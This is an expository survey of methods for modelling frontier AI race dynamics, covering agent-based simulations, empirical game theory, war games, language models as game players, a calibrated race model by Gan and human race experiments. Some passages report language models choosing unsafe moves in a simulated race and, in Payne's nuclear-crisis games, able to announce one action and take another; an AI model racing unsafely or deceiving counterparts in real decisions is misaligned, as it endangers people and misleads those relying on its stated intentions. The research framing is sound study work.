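The last step is a **sweep over the parameters**. Testing every combination of thresholds from 0 to 5 across the developers means 46,656 combinations, or almost 47 million runs if each is run 1,000 times. Modellers usually run a sample of the combinations instead. A Latin hypercube, for example, spreads a limited number of runs evenly over the range of every parameter.

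### Firms that learn to game the rules

Agent-based models of frontier developers are still rare. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) proposes a simulation laboratory for AI regulation that would also measure side effects, such as market concentration and compliance for show. The closest completed work concerns regulated firms in general. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) asks whether machine-readable rules also make it easier for firms to learn how close they can come to breaking them.

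The simulated firms learn from their own results through reinforcement learning. The measure of how much of their conduct lies close to the legal limit rises from 0.367 under ambiguous rules to 0.411 under computable ones. The same measure for the signal that the regulator's system monitors rises much more, from 0.281 to 0.403. Updating the rules regularly reduces harm to consumers slightly, from 0.202 to 0.194, but doesn't reliably stop firms from searching for the limit. With the same budget, an enforcement design meant to prevent gaming cuts the conduct measure by 0.032 to about 0.379, which is still higher than under ambiguous rules. If frontier developers learn in the same way, a published safety test would improve their test results more than their conduct.

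The study has 150 main runs, 288 runs in a Latin hypercube and 378 in a sweep. The sweep reuses the same random numbers for each version of the rules, so luck can't explain the differences between versions. The dataset has 2.88 million rows, but rows from the same run share a history, so the number of runs is a better guide to the study's precision. The firms are invented, and more runs can't show whether real firms would learn the same tactics. As *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues, such simulations are useful for revealing unintended consequences, not for prediction.

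### Simulating the payoffs, then solving the game

The thresholds in the six-developer example were assumptions, and a developer might do better by ignoring them. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) describes a method that can test for this. The modeller picks a few strategies and simulates each combination of them (a profile) many times. The modeller then puts the average results into a payoff table, solves it like any other game, and looks for a new strategy that would do better against the solution. That strategy is added to the table and the process starts again.

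With six developers and four strategies, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 profiles. If the developers are interchangeable, only the number using each strategy matters, which leaves 84 distinct profiles. The general formula for n players and k strategies is (n + k − 1)! / (n!(k − 1)!). If four American developers differ from two Chinese ones but are alike within each group, there are 350. But to check whether it is an equilibrium for six interchangeable developers all to pace, the modeller needs only that profile and the three in which one developer switches to another strategy.

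Wellman and colleagues give an example with three bidders and three goods, sold one after another. Each bidder offers 30, 50 or 70 per cent of what the next good would add to the value of those it has already won. In 10,000 simulations of each combination of strategies, a bidder earns 51.5 on average if all three offer 30 per cent. A bidder that switches to 50 per cent earns 44.2, and one that switches to 70 per cent earns 28.9, so it is an equilibrium for all three to offer 30 per cent. With five bidders it isn't, because a bidder that switches to 50 per cent while the others stay at 30 raises its average earnings from 37.6 to 39.2.

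The solution covers only the strategies in the table. In the three-bidder game, an offer of 40 per cent against two low bidders earns 50.5, so the equilibrium still holds when that offer is added. A modeller who averaged the payoffs of the neighbouring strategies to save time would have estimated 47.9. That error of 2.6 is larger than the gap of 1.0 that keeps the equilibrium in place, so guessing the payoffs on which the result depends is risky.

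*Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains* (2013) applies the method to compliance with a routing protocol for computer networks, starting with the most obvious strategies and adding others step by step. A study of a pacing agreement could likewise start with open racing and full compliance, and then add secret racing.

### Negotiation rules tested with learning agents

Strategies can also come from machine learning. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022) introduced RICE-N, a simulator of the world's climate and economy in which each region learns which choices bring it the most consumption over the long run. In each five-year step, the regions negotiate, then decide how much to save, cut emissions and trade, and what tariffs to impose. Researchers can change the negotiation rules while keeping everything else the same.

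Under one set of rules, each region proposes two minimum emissions cuts to every other region, one for itself and one for the region receiving the proposal. The recipient accepts or refuses. Each region must then cut emissions by at least the highest minimum set for it in any accepted proposal. Zhang and colleagues found that temperatures rose less with these negotiations than without them.

A year later, Renting, Wozny and colleagues (2023) found in *AI4GCC* that these rules worked better after one episode of training than after extensive training. After one episode, the regions had learned almost nothing, so they can't have been negotiating well. But the simulator enforced agreements by removing every choice that would break them. With 27 regions, even random proposals were almost certain to include a demanding one. Suppose that regions propose cuts at random from ten levels and accept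 half of the proposals they receive. Each region is party to 52 proposals, so it has a 93 per cent chance of being bound to the highest level.

Renting and colleagues also found that tariffs did not harm the targeted region and slightly hurt the region that imposed them. They then ran all 100,000 combinations of five kinds of action, with every region acting the same way. These runs produced only 100 distinct pairs of climate and economic scores, because only saving and emissions cuts affected the scores. The regions had no way to punish each other, so they had nothing to bargain with.

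*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a more recent comparison in RICE-N found that a climate club with border tariffs sustained itself in the configurations tested. A modeller should check whether tariffs in the newer version hurt their targets before applying that result to export controls on AI chips.

Moll-Elsborg and colleagues replaced forced compliance with a penalty for breaking a commitment. In their model, four identical countries negotiate and act every year for 70 years. Rewards are negative because they measure costs. If all four countries made the same fixed effort, the total reward would be −87.1.

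| Penalty | Total reward, range over three runs | Highest average commitment accepted by a country | Peak warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.5 to −88.2 | – | 1.54–1.56 |
| Low | −85.9 to −85.1 | 0.68 | 1.47–1.48 |
| Medium | −85.6 to −85.3 | 0.83 | 1.47 |
| High | −88.5 to −85.7 | 0.32 | 1.47–1.48 |

Moll-Elsborg and colleagues conclude that moderate penalties improve cooperation while very strong ones discourage ambitious commitments. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. There were only three runs at each penalty level, the best result under a high penalty is as good as some under a low one, and peak warming barely differs. The medium penalty had already eliminated violations, so a larger one gives a country that keeps its promises no new reason to refuse ambitious commitments. Countries may refuse them because of how they learn. Early in training, they act almost at random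 and break commitments by accident, so a heavy penalty could teach them to accept none.

### War games with human players

Human players can also choose the strategies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and James Fox ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had eight to twelve players in four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies. Each turn represents two years, and in it a team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among possible advances in AI. Teams commit to their choices without seeing each other's, and can keep some of their own secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, partly by rolling dice.

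In a discussion led by Alexander Saeri, the three facilitators identified 12 recurring patterns. Teams stole model weights or research secrets in game after game. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from deploying the most advanced AI. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop that AI jointly, and teams often defected from these agreements. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. No team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game. The better endings usually followed early coordination between states or a pause before the last stage of development.

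Such counts are not reliable estimates of real-world probabilities. Zero delays in 43 games would put the chance of a delay below 7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, if the games were independent trials of the real situation. But the players were mostly people interested in AI risk, and they lost nothing real if the world ended. They also knew that the game would be over within hours, which gave them the same reason to defect as players who know the last round of a repeated game. This may be why several teams often reached the most advanced AI together on the final turn.

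The facilitators also influenced the results. They designed the game for companies to outpace governments that didn't act early, so it isn't surprising that governments usually fell behind. They relied on memory for many of the 43 games because they had filled in reports for only 17. They acknowledge most of these limits.

War games are better at suggesting what a model should include. Gruetzemacher and his colleagues came to believe that a good outcome often requires an agreement that protects each state's autonomy if the other wins. The earlier sabotage example supports this. In that example, an attack works 83 per cent of the time and brings an expected loss of 100 from the risk of war. A state that would lose 150 from its rival's success is better off attacking. If a guarantee it believes reduces the loss from its rival's success to 100, it is better off holding back.

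### Language models as players

Games with human players are slow to run. Intelligence Rising averaged about 11 a year, whereas language models can play thousands. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) describes a wider change in agent-based modelling, from actors that follow explicit rules to language models that interpret their situation, remember past events and choose for themselves. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) has language models play the users, developers and regulators of AI, but the developers do not compete directly with each other.

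*Humans Are More Diverse*, from August 2026, tests seven language models on a two-player race that human volunteers had already played. In each round, each company chooses safe or unsafe work, and unsafe work is 50 per cent faster, as in the evolutionary examples. After the fifth round, the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending at each step. The leader wins 100 but may lose everything it has earned, with a probability equal to a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of its choices that were unsafe. If the maximum is 60 per cent, a leader that chose unsafe work in three of nine rounds has a 20 per cent chance of losing everything.

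In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent, GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent and the three Gemini models between 73 and 83 per cent. People averaged 56 per cent, close to GPT-5.4-nano's rate, but their patterns of play differed. A clustering program found eleven common patterns, all of which appeared in the people's games. Over half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them, and all of Claude Opus 5's fitted just two. A simulation that used a single model for every company would therefore mainly measure how that model plays.

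The prompt can affect the results more than the choice of model does. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised the share of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Modellers who write such descriptions therefore largely determine the result.

Two of the models also played with more companies. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither shows the steady rise in risk that most of the earlier race models predict. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so these results don't isolate the effect of the number of players.

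### Did the model understand the game?

A language model can make a valid choice without understanding the game, so the same paper audited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 685 answers to questions about the race. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. It was much less accurate at scoring a finished race (53 per cent), working out the current state (37 per cent), updating that state after a new round (22 per cent) and calculating expected payoffs (17 per cent). Larger models would probably do better, but none of the seven in the main comparison took the audit, even though the paper recommends this check.

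Qwen's answers and play also changed between wordings that meant the same thing. Rephrasing a question altered its answer in 12 of 41 pairs, though only three of these changes affected whether the answer was correct. In another test, the model chose between the letters P and Q instead of "safe" and "unsafe". Changing the story around the game shifted its choices by as much as 34 percentage points over a whole race when P meant safe, but made no difference when Q meant safe. The experiment didn't fully separate the meaning of the letters from the order of the runs. The model failed the comprehension test for this version too, so its choices aren't evidence of how it would trade safety for speed in a game it understood.

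Crisis simulations are just as sensitive to the scenario. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Each turn, a model forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight with one. The numbers are small and the crises also differed in other ways, but a ranking based on one kind of game would have been wrong for the other.

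Payne also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Simulations with language-model players may therefore exaggerate the danger of escalation between real governments.

### Separating findings from artefacts

The first check on an agent-based model is whether it reproduces a case that has already been solved. A program for the earlier race, in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety, should give a 33 per cent risk of disaster with two identical firms and 44 per cent with five. The modeller can then replace the trained agents with random ones. If the result remains, learning didn't produce it. The modeller can also change the order in which agents move, to see whether the result holds under other reasonable orders. Ideally, a second programmer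 should also rebuild the model from its written description, because rerunning the same code repeats any mistakes in it.

War games need several facilitators to run the same scenario with similar groups, and judges who don't know which result the designers expect. The designers should write down their expectations before play starts. They can also end the game at a random time, as in the language-model race, to see whether players still rush to deploy when they can't tell which turn is the last.

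The same language models that play the game should take the comprehension test. The modeller should try every combination of labels and option order, reword the instructions, and repeat the game with models from different companies.

The margin of error also depends on what counts as one observation. In one experiment, Qwen played 30 races with a prompt that spelled out the immediate consequences of each choice, and 61 per cent of its 558 decisions were unsafe. If these decisions were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. But an early choice affects all the later ones in the same race, and *Humans Are More Diverse* gives a margin about twice as large. Without the extra information, 52 per cent of the model's decisions were unsafe, and the ranges for the two conditions overlap.

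## Putting numbers into a model

A model with invented numbers can show that a result is possible. To estimate how fast companies will race, or how much a rule would slow them, a modeller has to calibrate the model by setting its parameters so that it reproduces chosen facts or assumed targets. The modeller chooses the targets, records which other inputs are measurements and which are assumptions, and solves for the remaining parameters. Finally, the modeller varies each input and reports where the results change or the model no longer fits the targets.

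Suppose the target is a 75 per cent chance of disaster over an 18-month race, and the hazard is constant. The chance of surviving 18 months at a monthly hazard of λ is e^(−18λ), so λ has to be 7.7 per cent. This figure only restates the target as a monthly rate. The same target over a nine-month race would give 15.4 per cent. If the modeller splits the hazard into two parts, the target determines only their sum.

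A model with more parameters can be more detailed, but it is harder to check. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, an earlier forecasting model. Changing one of those 33, which determines whether the length of the tasks AI can do grows faster than exponentially, could move the arrival of AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2049.

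### Compute, capability and hazard

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is a useful example because Gan labels each number as a target, an assumption or a fitted value. In its model, three companies divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed the shares are 50, 5 and 45 per cent.

Capability is an index that starts at 0, when AI automates coding, and ends at 1, when AI surpasses top human experts in every field. Gan calls the time between these points the takeoff period. Progress depends on the square root of the computing power used for research, and research becomes ten times as productive over the period because better models help with it. At full speed, the first half of the index takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Halving the share of computing power used for research to 25 per cent lengthens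 the period only from 18 months to 22, partly because total computing power doubles every six months.

The hazard at each moment is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S).

Here h is the state hazard, from having a model in use, k is the step hazard, from advancing, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. S grows by 0.086 a month, so a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36 per cent of what it would have been. The cumulative hazard, H, is the total hazard over the takeoff period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 per cent chance corresponds to an H of 1.39. Gan counts no hazard after the index reaches 1, assuming that an AI still under control at that point can help to align its successors.

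### Where the numbers come from

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | Target from the AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Target from the AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause | 40% | Adapted from the AI Futures Project |
| Number of companies | 3 | AI Futures Project |
| Division of computing power | 50/5/45 | Assumed |
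| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Assumed |
| Prize, as a share of everything the companies could lose | 50% | Assumed |
| Growth of safety knowledge | 0.086 a month | Fitted to the 40% |
| Advantage from a one-month head start | 7.8% better odds | Fitted to the 50% research share |

Nobody measured any of these figures. The first four come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group said it was "highly uncertain" about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and gave the figures "for the sake of example". Gan likewise presents the results as a scenario, not as estimates.

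The 40 per cent figure was originally for a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan models this as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which safety research continues. The pause itself adds about 0.02 to the cumulative hazard. If safety knowledge grows by 0.086 a month, the hazard after the pause falls from 1.39 to 0.49. The total is 0.51, which gives a probability of 40 per cent.

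The original judgement may be too hopeful. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published on the same group's blog, Westover (2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Companies might therefore continue as before, but with approval. If the policy reduced the risk only to 50 per cent, Gan's model could not reproduce the assumed race, because the limit is about 49 per cent.

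The division of computing power is the easiest assumption to replace with a measurement. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors verify the figures. In their example, 64 per cent of computing power goes to capability research and 19 per cent to customers, but those figures are illustrative too.

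### Why three companies race

Gan's main tool is the value of a month, V, which is how much the cumulative hazard, H, falls if all three companies finish a month later. When each company puts half its computing power into research, V is 8.3 per cent, meaning that H falls by 0.083.

Under a common rule, which sets the same research share for all three companies, one of them still wins the prize, so a month's delay costs them only the 0.25 per cent by which they discount later profits. The best rule for them jointly therefore slows research until V has fallen to 0.25 per cent.

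A company that slows down alone loses the same 0.25 per cent, plus 2.5 per cent because its chance of winning the prize falls. It reduces the hazard by only V/3, since its own systems cause a third of the danger. It accepts the delay only if V/3 is more than 2.75 per cent, so V has to exceed 8.3 per cent, which is 33 times the figure for the common rule.

| | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
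|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard its research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They race, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 69-month figure depends heavily on the growth of computing power, which would increase about 2,900-fold in that time. By the end, 0.06 per cent of a company's computing power would be more than three times what a racing company used for research at the start.

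A rule that bound only American companies might not last that long. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States halted, and Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals. The last row, with a risk of 47 per cent, may therefore be closer to what a domestic rule could achieve. Lifland (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires international coordination. Parrack (*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) is more optimistic about slowing down at home, because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China.

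### How much of the race is due to the prize?

The companies go faster than the common rule because they are competing for the prize and because each ignores the harm its speed does to its rivals (an externality).

If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75 to 12 per cent. That closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between the race and the common rule, or 91 per cent of the gap. If Gan removes the externality first, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the effects of the contest and the externality multiply. A company that counts only a third of the danger needs a reduction in hazard three times as large to offset any gain from speed, including its better chance at the prize.

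Gan also reports the average over the two orders, 65 per cent. This average is the contest's Shapley value, calculated the same way as a country's share of a joint project. It divides the credit fairly, but a regulator who could remove only one of the forces would need the separate figures.

All these percentages depend on how Gan fitted the contest. At a research share of 50 per cent, V is 8.3 per cent. Discounting and the externality together explain 0.75 percentage points of this, and Gan attributes the other 7.5 to the contest. If companies race because they doubt the danger or because their investors are impatient, Gan's method would still attribute that to competition for the prize. The research share determines only the product of the prize's size and the advantage of a head start, so Gan had to assume one to calculate the other.

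### One company slows down, or all of them publish

If one company alone adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06 per cent, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as under a rule that binds all three. Most of that drop comes from the company's own restraint, since the risk would have been 61 per cent if its rivals had not slowed at all.

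Gan's formulas also show why no company would volunteer to be cautious. The cautious company's chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1 per cent, and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though everyone is safer. Each rival's payoff more than doubles. Under the common rule, each of the three would get more than three times what it gets by racing, but any one of them could gain by speeding up again, so a voluntary pledge would not hold.

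Publishing all capability findings immediately stops any company from getting ahead and also removes the externality. Each company's research then affects a shared hazard and a shared arrival date in the same proportion, so the company gives the two the same relative weight as they have under the common rule. The average research share falls to 0.06 per cent, although the companies needn't all contribute equally. Larsen and Dean's proposal would not have this effect, because it would make public how much computing power goes to research but leave the discoveries secret.

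### Why the White House accord would not slow the race

Gan's prediction that the accord won't slow the race is the same under any choice of numbers, because nothing in the accord enters the condition that determines a company's speed.

Audits could still reduce the risk by leading companies to do more safety work. Gan tests this by requiring every company to give a quarter of its computing power to safety. Racing companies then face a risk of 53.6 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent if a common rule also limited their research. Under Gan's formulas, the risk would be about 46 per cent if the companies kept research at 50 per cent, but they respond to the added safety by racing faster.

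That response is exaggerated. The companies raise research to 75 per cent, which leaves no computing power for customers. They can do this only because the model leaves income from customers out of their payoff. If the rest of the model is right, a real company's response would probably put the risk between 46 and 53.6 per cent.

More productive safety research has a similar effect. If safety knowledge grew 25 per cent faster, the risk at an unchanged speed would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But racing companies would increase their research share to 61 per cent, which would bring the risk back up to 66 per cent. If the risk at full speed is only 25 per cent, moving computing power from customers to safety work, as in Gan's companion paper, cuts the risk to 14 per cent.

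The prediction about the accord also assumes that the companies already know how dangerous their systems are. If audits convinced all three that the hazard was twice what they had believed at every level of capability, they would stop racing where Gan's original V is about 4 per cent, and cut research from 50 per cent of their computing power to about 7 per cent. The accord could therefore slow development by changing beliefs, even without a limit on speed. But a company might learn only about its own systems, since its rivals needn't share their audits. Gan also leaves out the possibility that a board committee delays a model until the company has fixed a problem.

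### Where the fit breaks down

Gan varies one input at a time and usually refits the other parameters. In the two rows below with short takeoff periods, the advantage from a head start stays at its original value.

| Change | Risk when racing | Risk under common rule | Gap closed by removing the contest first | Average over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 5.8% | 91% | 65% |
| Risk of 25% at full speed | 25% | 3.8% | 69% | 44% |
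| Takeoff in 36 months | 75% | 3.8% | 92% | 69% |
| Takeoff in 12 months | 79% | 7.9% | 92% | 65% |
| Takeoff in 9 months | 77% | 9.8% | 91% | 66% |

The common rule is much safer than racing in every row. When Gan refits the model to other assumptions about compute growth, the number of companies and the mix of hazards, removing the contest first still closes between 69 and 96 per cent of the gap. The claim that the contest is the main cause is less secure, because the externality accounts for more of the gap on average if the risk at full speed is 25 per cent.

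If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no head-start advantage of any size makes companies choose a research share of 50 per cent. With an 18-month takeoff, the extra safety knowledge from a month's delay adds 10.8 percentage points and the longer exposure subtracts 2.6, so delay is clearly valuable. With a nine-month takeoff, the knowledge adds 11.0 points but the exposure subtracts 6.4, because the same total danger is concentrated in half the time. V then peaks at a research share of 16 per cent and declines at higher shares. A company whose rivals were at 50 per cent would do better to slow almost to a stop or to race as fast as possible than to match them.

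Companies can still race hard in a short takeoff. With the original advantage from a head start, they put 95 per cent of their computing power into research, the most the model allows. The combination that fails is a short takeoff with companies racing at only half their capacity.

A short takeoff is a serious possibility. According to Gan, the AI Futures Model's median forecasts for the length of the takeoff ran from 9 to 18 months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) have since given a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts before 2028. If it does, the whole takeoff will last less than 14 months, unless AI had already automated coding when they published in November.

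Others expect slower progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapts the group's model and finds that one assumption about how quickly AI learns to judge whether research results have real value delays AI that surpasses top experts from June 2027 to February 2029.

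The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, because discounting and the externality alone then push companies past a research share of 50 per cent, without any prize. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, but those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, and the risk should be higher with one.

Changing one input at a time can hide how close a model is to failing. Gan assumes three companies, but five of the accord's signatories develop frontier models. With five companies, each counts only a fifth of the danger, and Gan's formulas imply that the fit fails at any risk below about 19 per cent, compared with 11.8 per cent for three companies.

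## Testing models against behaviour and history

Gan's model gives a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe because Gan chose the parameters to produce that figure. Such a fit shows that a model can match its targets, but not that it describes the world correctly. Validation requires evidence that the modeller did not use to build the model.

### What each kind of test can show

Modellers can sometimes check an assumption directly. For example, they can check the assumption that second place is worth nothing against the profits of companies that finished second in earlier technology races. If the assumption is false, every conclusion that depends on it loses its support, but even if it is true, the players may not reason in the way the model describes.

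A comparative prediction is a claim about how behaviour changes when one condition changes. In most race models, for example, developers put more into speed when another rival joins. Researchers can test this without knowing exact payoffs, but only if nothing else important changes at the same time, which is rare outside a laboratory.

A forecast tests a model's assumptions, reasoning and inputs together, so a failure doesn't show which of them was wrong, and a success may be luck. The Brier score measures the accuracy of a probability forecast as the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25, so a useful model has to average less than that.

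Evidence can distinguish two models only where their predictions differ. A prisoner's dilemma predicts that developers will race, but so does a stag hunt in which they distrust each other, so more evidence of racing can't distinguish them. The predictions differ when a developer is sure that its rivals will hold back, because it would still race in a prisoner's dilemma but would hold back too in a stag hunt.

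### A race between paid volunteers

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the most direct test so far and reported it in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through the research volunteer website Prolific, and 340 finished. Each person played one of two companies in a race, and language models later played the same race.

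A safe move advances a company by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. Unsafe moves also earn more points each round. Two safe players get 1 point each and two unsafe players get 2 each. If only one player is unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6. The race ends at random after at least five rounds, and the winner gets 100 points, worth £2, but may lose everything. Only the winner runs this risk, which rises in proportion to their share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

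Before collecting data, the researchers registered their hypotheses. They expected safer play when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected players' taste for risk, measured by a separate choice among gambles, to predict unsafe moves. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players made unsafe moves 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk. The samples were large enough that a true difference of more than about 7 percentage points is unlikely.

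Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent version later, after noticing that people weren't playing as their original model predicted. Unsafe moves rose to 64 per cent. The rise was significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that adjusted for age, sex and nationality. The researchers also ran the three versions on different dates with different people. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the analysed players in the 10 per cent version and 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version, so part of the difference in unsafe moves may come from who took part.

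The data did not support the study's main hypotheses, so the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players tended to follow their rivals. The odds of an unsafe move were about 2.3 times as high if the rival's previous move had been unsafe. People who started with an unsafe move also made more unsafe moves later, though this effect fell just short of the usual 5 per cent significance threshold in the fullest regression.

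The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just moved safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. But when a player's own last move had been unsafe, a lead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. A regression that averages over these situations finds no significant effect of position.

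The researchers had also registered a different form of regression, which allows for some pairs being consistently more reckless than others. In that regression, the rival's last move and the player's position both narrowly miss statistical significance at the 5 per cent level. As the paper acknowledges, a rival's last move also reflects everything both players did earlier, so none of these associations shows that one unsafe move causes the next.

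### What the fitted model explains

After seeing the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model that adds a fourth strategy to the earlier three (always safe, always unsafe and conditionally safe). A player using the new strategy starts unsafe and then copies the rival.

Equilibrium analysis of this game shows that, oddly, its rules can make it better to come second on purpose. In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who are always unsafe would each expect 68 points if there were no risk, but only 6.8 if the maximum risk is 90 per cent. A conditionally safe player facing an always-unsafe one moves safely once, then copies the unsafe moves and stays half a step behind. It never wins the prize, but it collects 16.6 points without any risk. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, always playing unsafe is the better choice against such an opponent, because two unsafe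 players expect 27.2 points each.

| Maximum risk | Equilibrium strategy | Unsafe moves if everyone uses it | Unsafe moves in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always unsafe, or start unsafe and copy | 100% | 64% |
| 60% | Always unsafe, or start unsafe and copy | 100% | 56% |
| 90% | Conditionally safe | 0% | 56% |

The equilibrium prediction was that going from 60 to 90 per cent would change everyone's behaviour, but the average changed by less than one percentage point.

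The evolutionary version fits better because it lets players choose badly. It fits best with a selection strength, β, of 0.01 and a mutation rate of 5 per cent. At that β, a player who sees another strategy earning 50 points more (half the prize) copies it with probability 0.62, not much above the 0.5 of a random choice.

Such weak selection means payoffs explain only a little of what people did. If payoffs had no influence at all, the four strategies would be equally common and exactly half of all moves would be unsafe, because each strategy has a mirror image among the other three. That leaves a difference of 6 to 14 percentage points for the payoffs to explain. The low β may reflect confusion, boredom, differences between people or motives other than money, and the fit doesn't show which.

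The fit is also calibration rather than validation, because the researchers chose the strategies and β after seeing the results. Validating the model would require fixing both, predicting how people will play at a maximum risk of, say, 30 per cent, and only then running the experiment.

### Can volunteers stand in for companies?

People playing for £2 may behave differently from companies competing for trillions of dollars. Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) compared experiments run on both political elites and ordinary people, and found that the two groups generally responded in similar ways. But the participants answered alone, whereas a frontier developer's decision to shorten its tests passes through engineers, lawyers, executives and a board, any of whom might stop it or push it further.

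The rules of the game are a more serious problem than the players. An unsafe move earns 1.4 points more in that round than a safe one, whatever the rival does. Only winners face a setback, so a player who expects to lose gives up nothing by making an unsafe move. A leader heading for about 115 points in a nine-round race, with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, gives up nearly 8 points of expected winnings for the same 1.4. Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the behaviour of players who are behind to a fear of falling behind, but the payoffs alone could produce it. In a race where a disaster would affect every developer, those who are behind would not be protected from it.

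Earlier experiments on patent races give mixed results. David Zizzo's *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment* (2002) tested the Harris and Vickers model, in which the leader tries harder than the follower and both try harder as the gap narrows. Tied players did invest more near the end of the race. But leaders invested no more than followers who weren't far behind, and a widening gap didn't turn the race into a near-monopoly. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support. In a later experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, effort was highest when players were tied, lower for leaders and lowest for followers, which is much closer to the theory.

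In a patent race, a follower who gives up saves the cost of research, whereas in Fernández Domingos and Han's race, slowing down saves nothing and loses points. Followers who give up in the first game and gamble in the second may therefore be responding sensibly to different rules. It is unclear which rules are closer to those AI developers face. A developer that drops out saves billions of dollars, as in a patent race, but one that stays in can also save money by skipping safety work.

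### What arms races and treaties show

Arms races offer real stakes and real governments, but no control over what else was happening. The classic model is Lewis Fry Richardson's, in which each state's military spending changes by

k × (rival's spending) − a × (own spending) + g.

Here k measures how strongly the state reacts to its rival, a is the burden of what it already spends, and g is its underlying hostility. If both states have the same k and a, spending stabilises when a is larger than k and grows without limit when k is larger.

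Economists have estimated arms-race equations for many pairs of rivals. Paul Dunne and Ron Smith's review, *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (2007), treats India and Pakistan as one of the better cases for the model, but finds that estimates in this field are often unstable. Two states may also spend more at the same time for a shared reason, such as a new weapon or a growing economy. The same problem arises in studying AI developers, because if cheaper chips led them all to train larger models, each would appear to be responding to the others.

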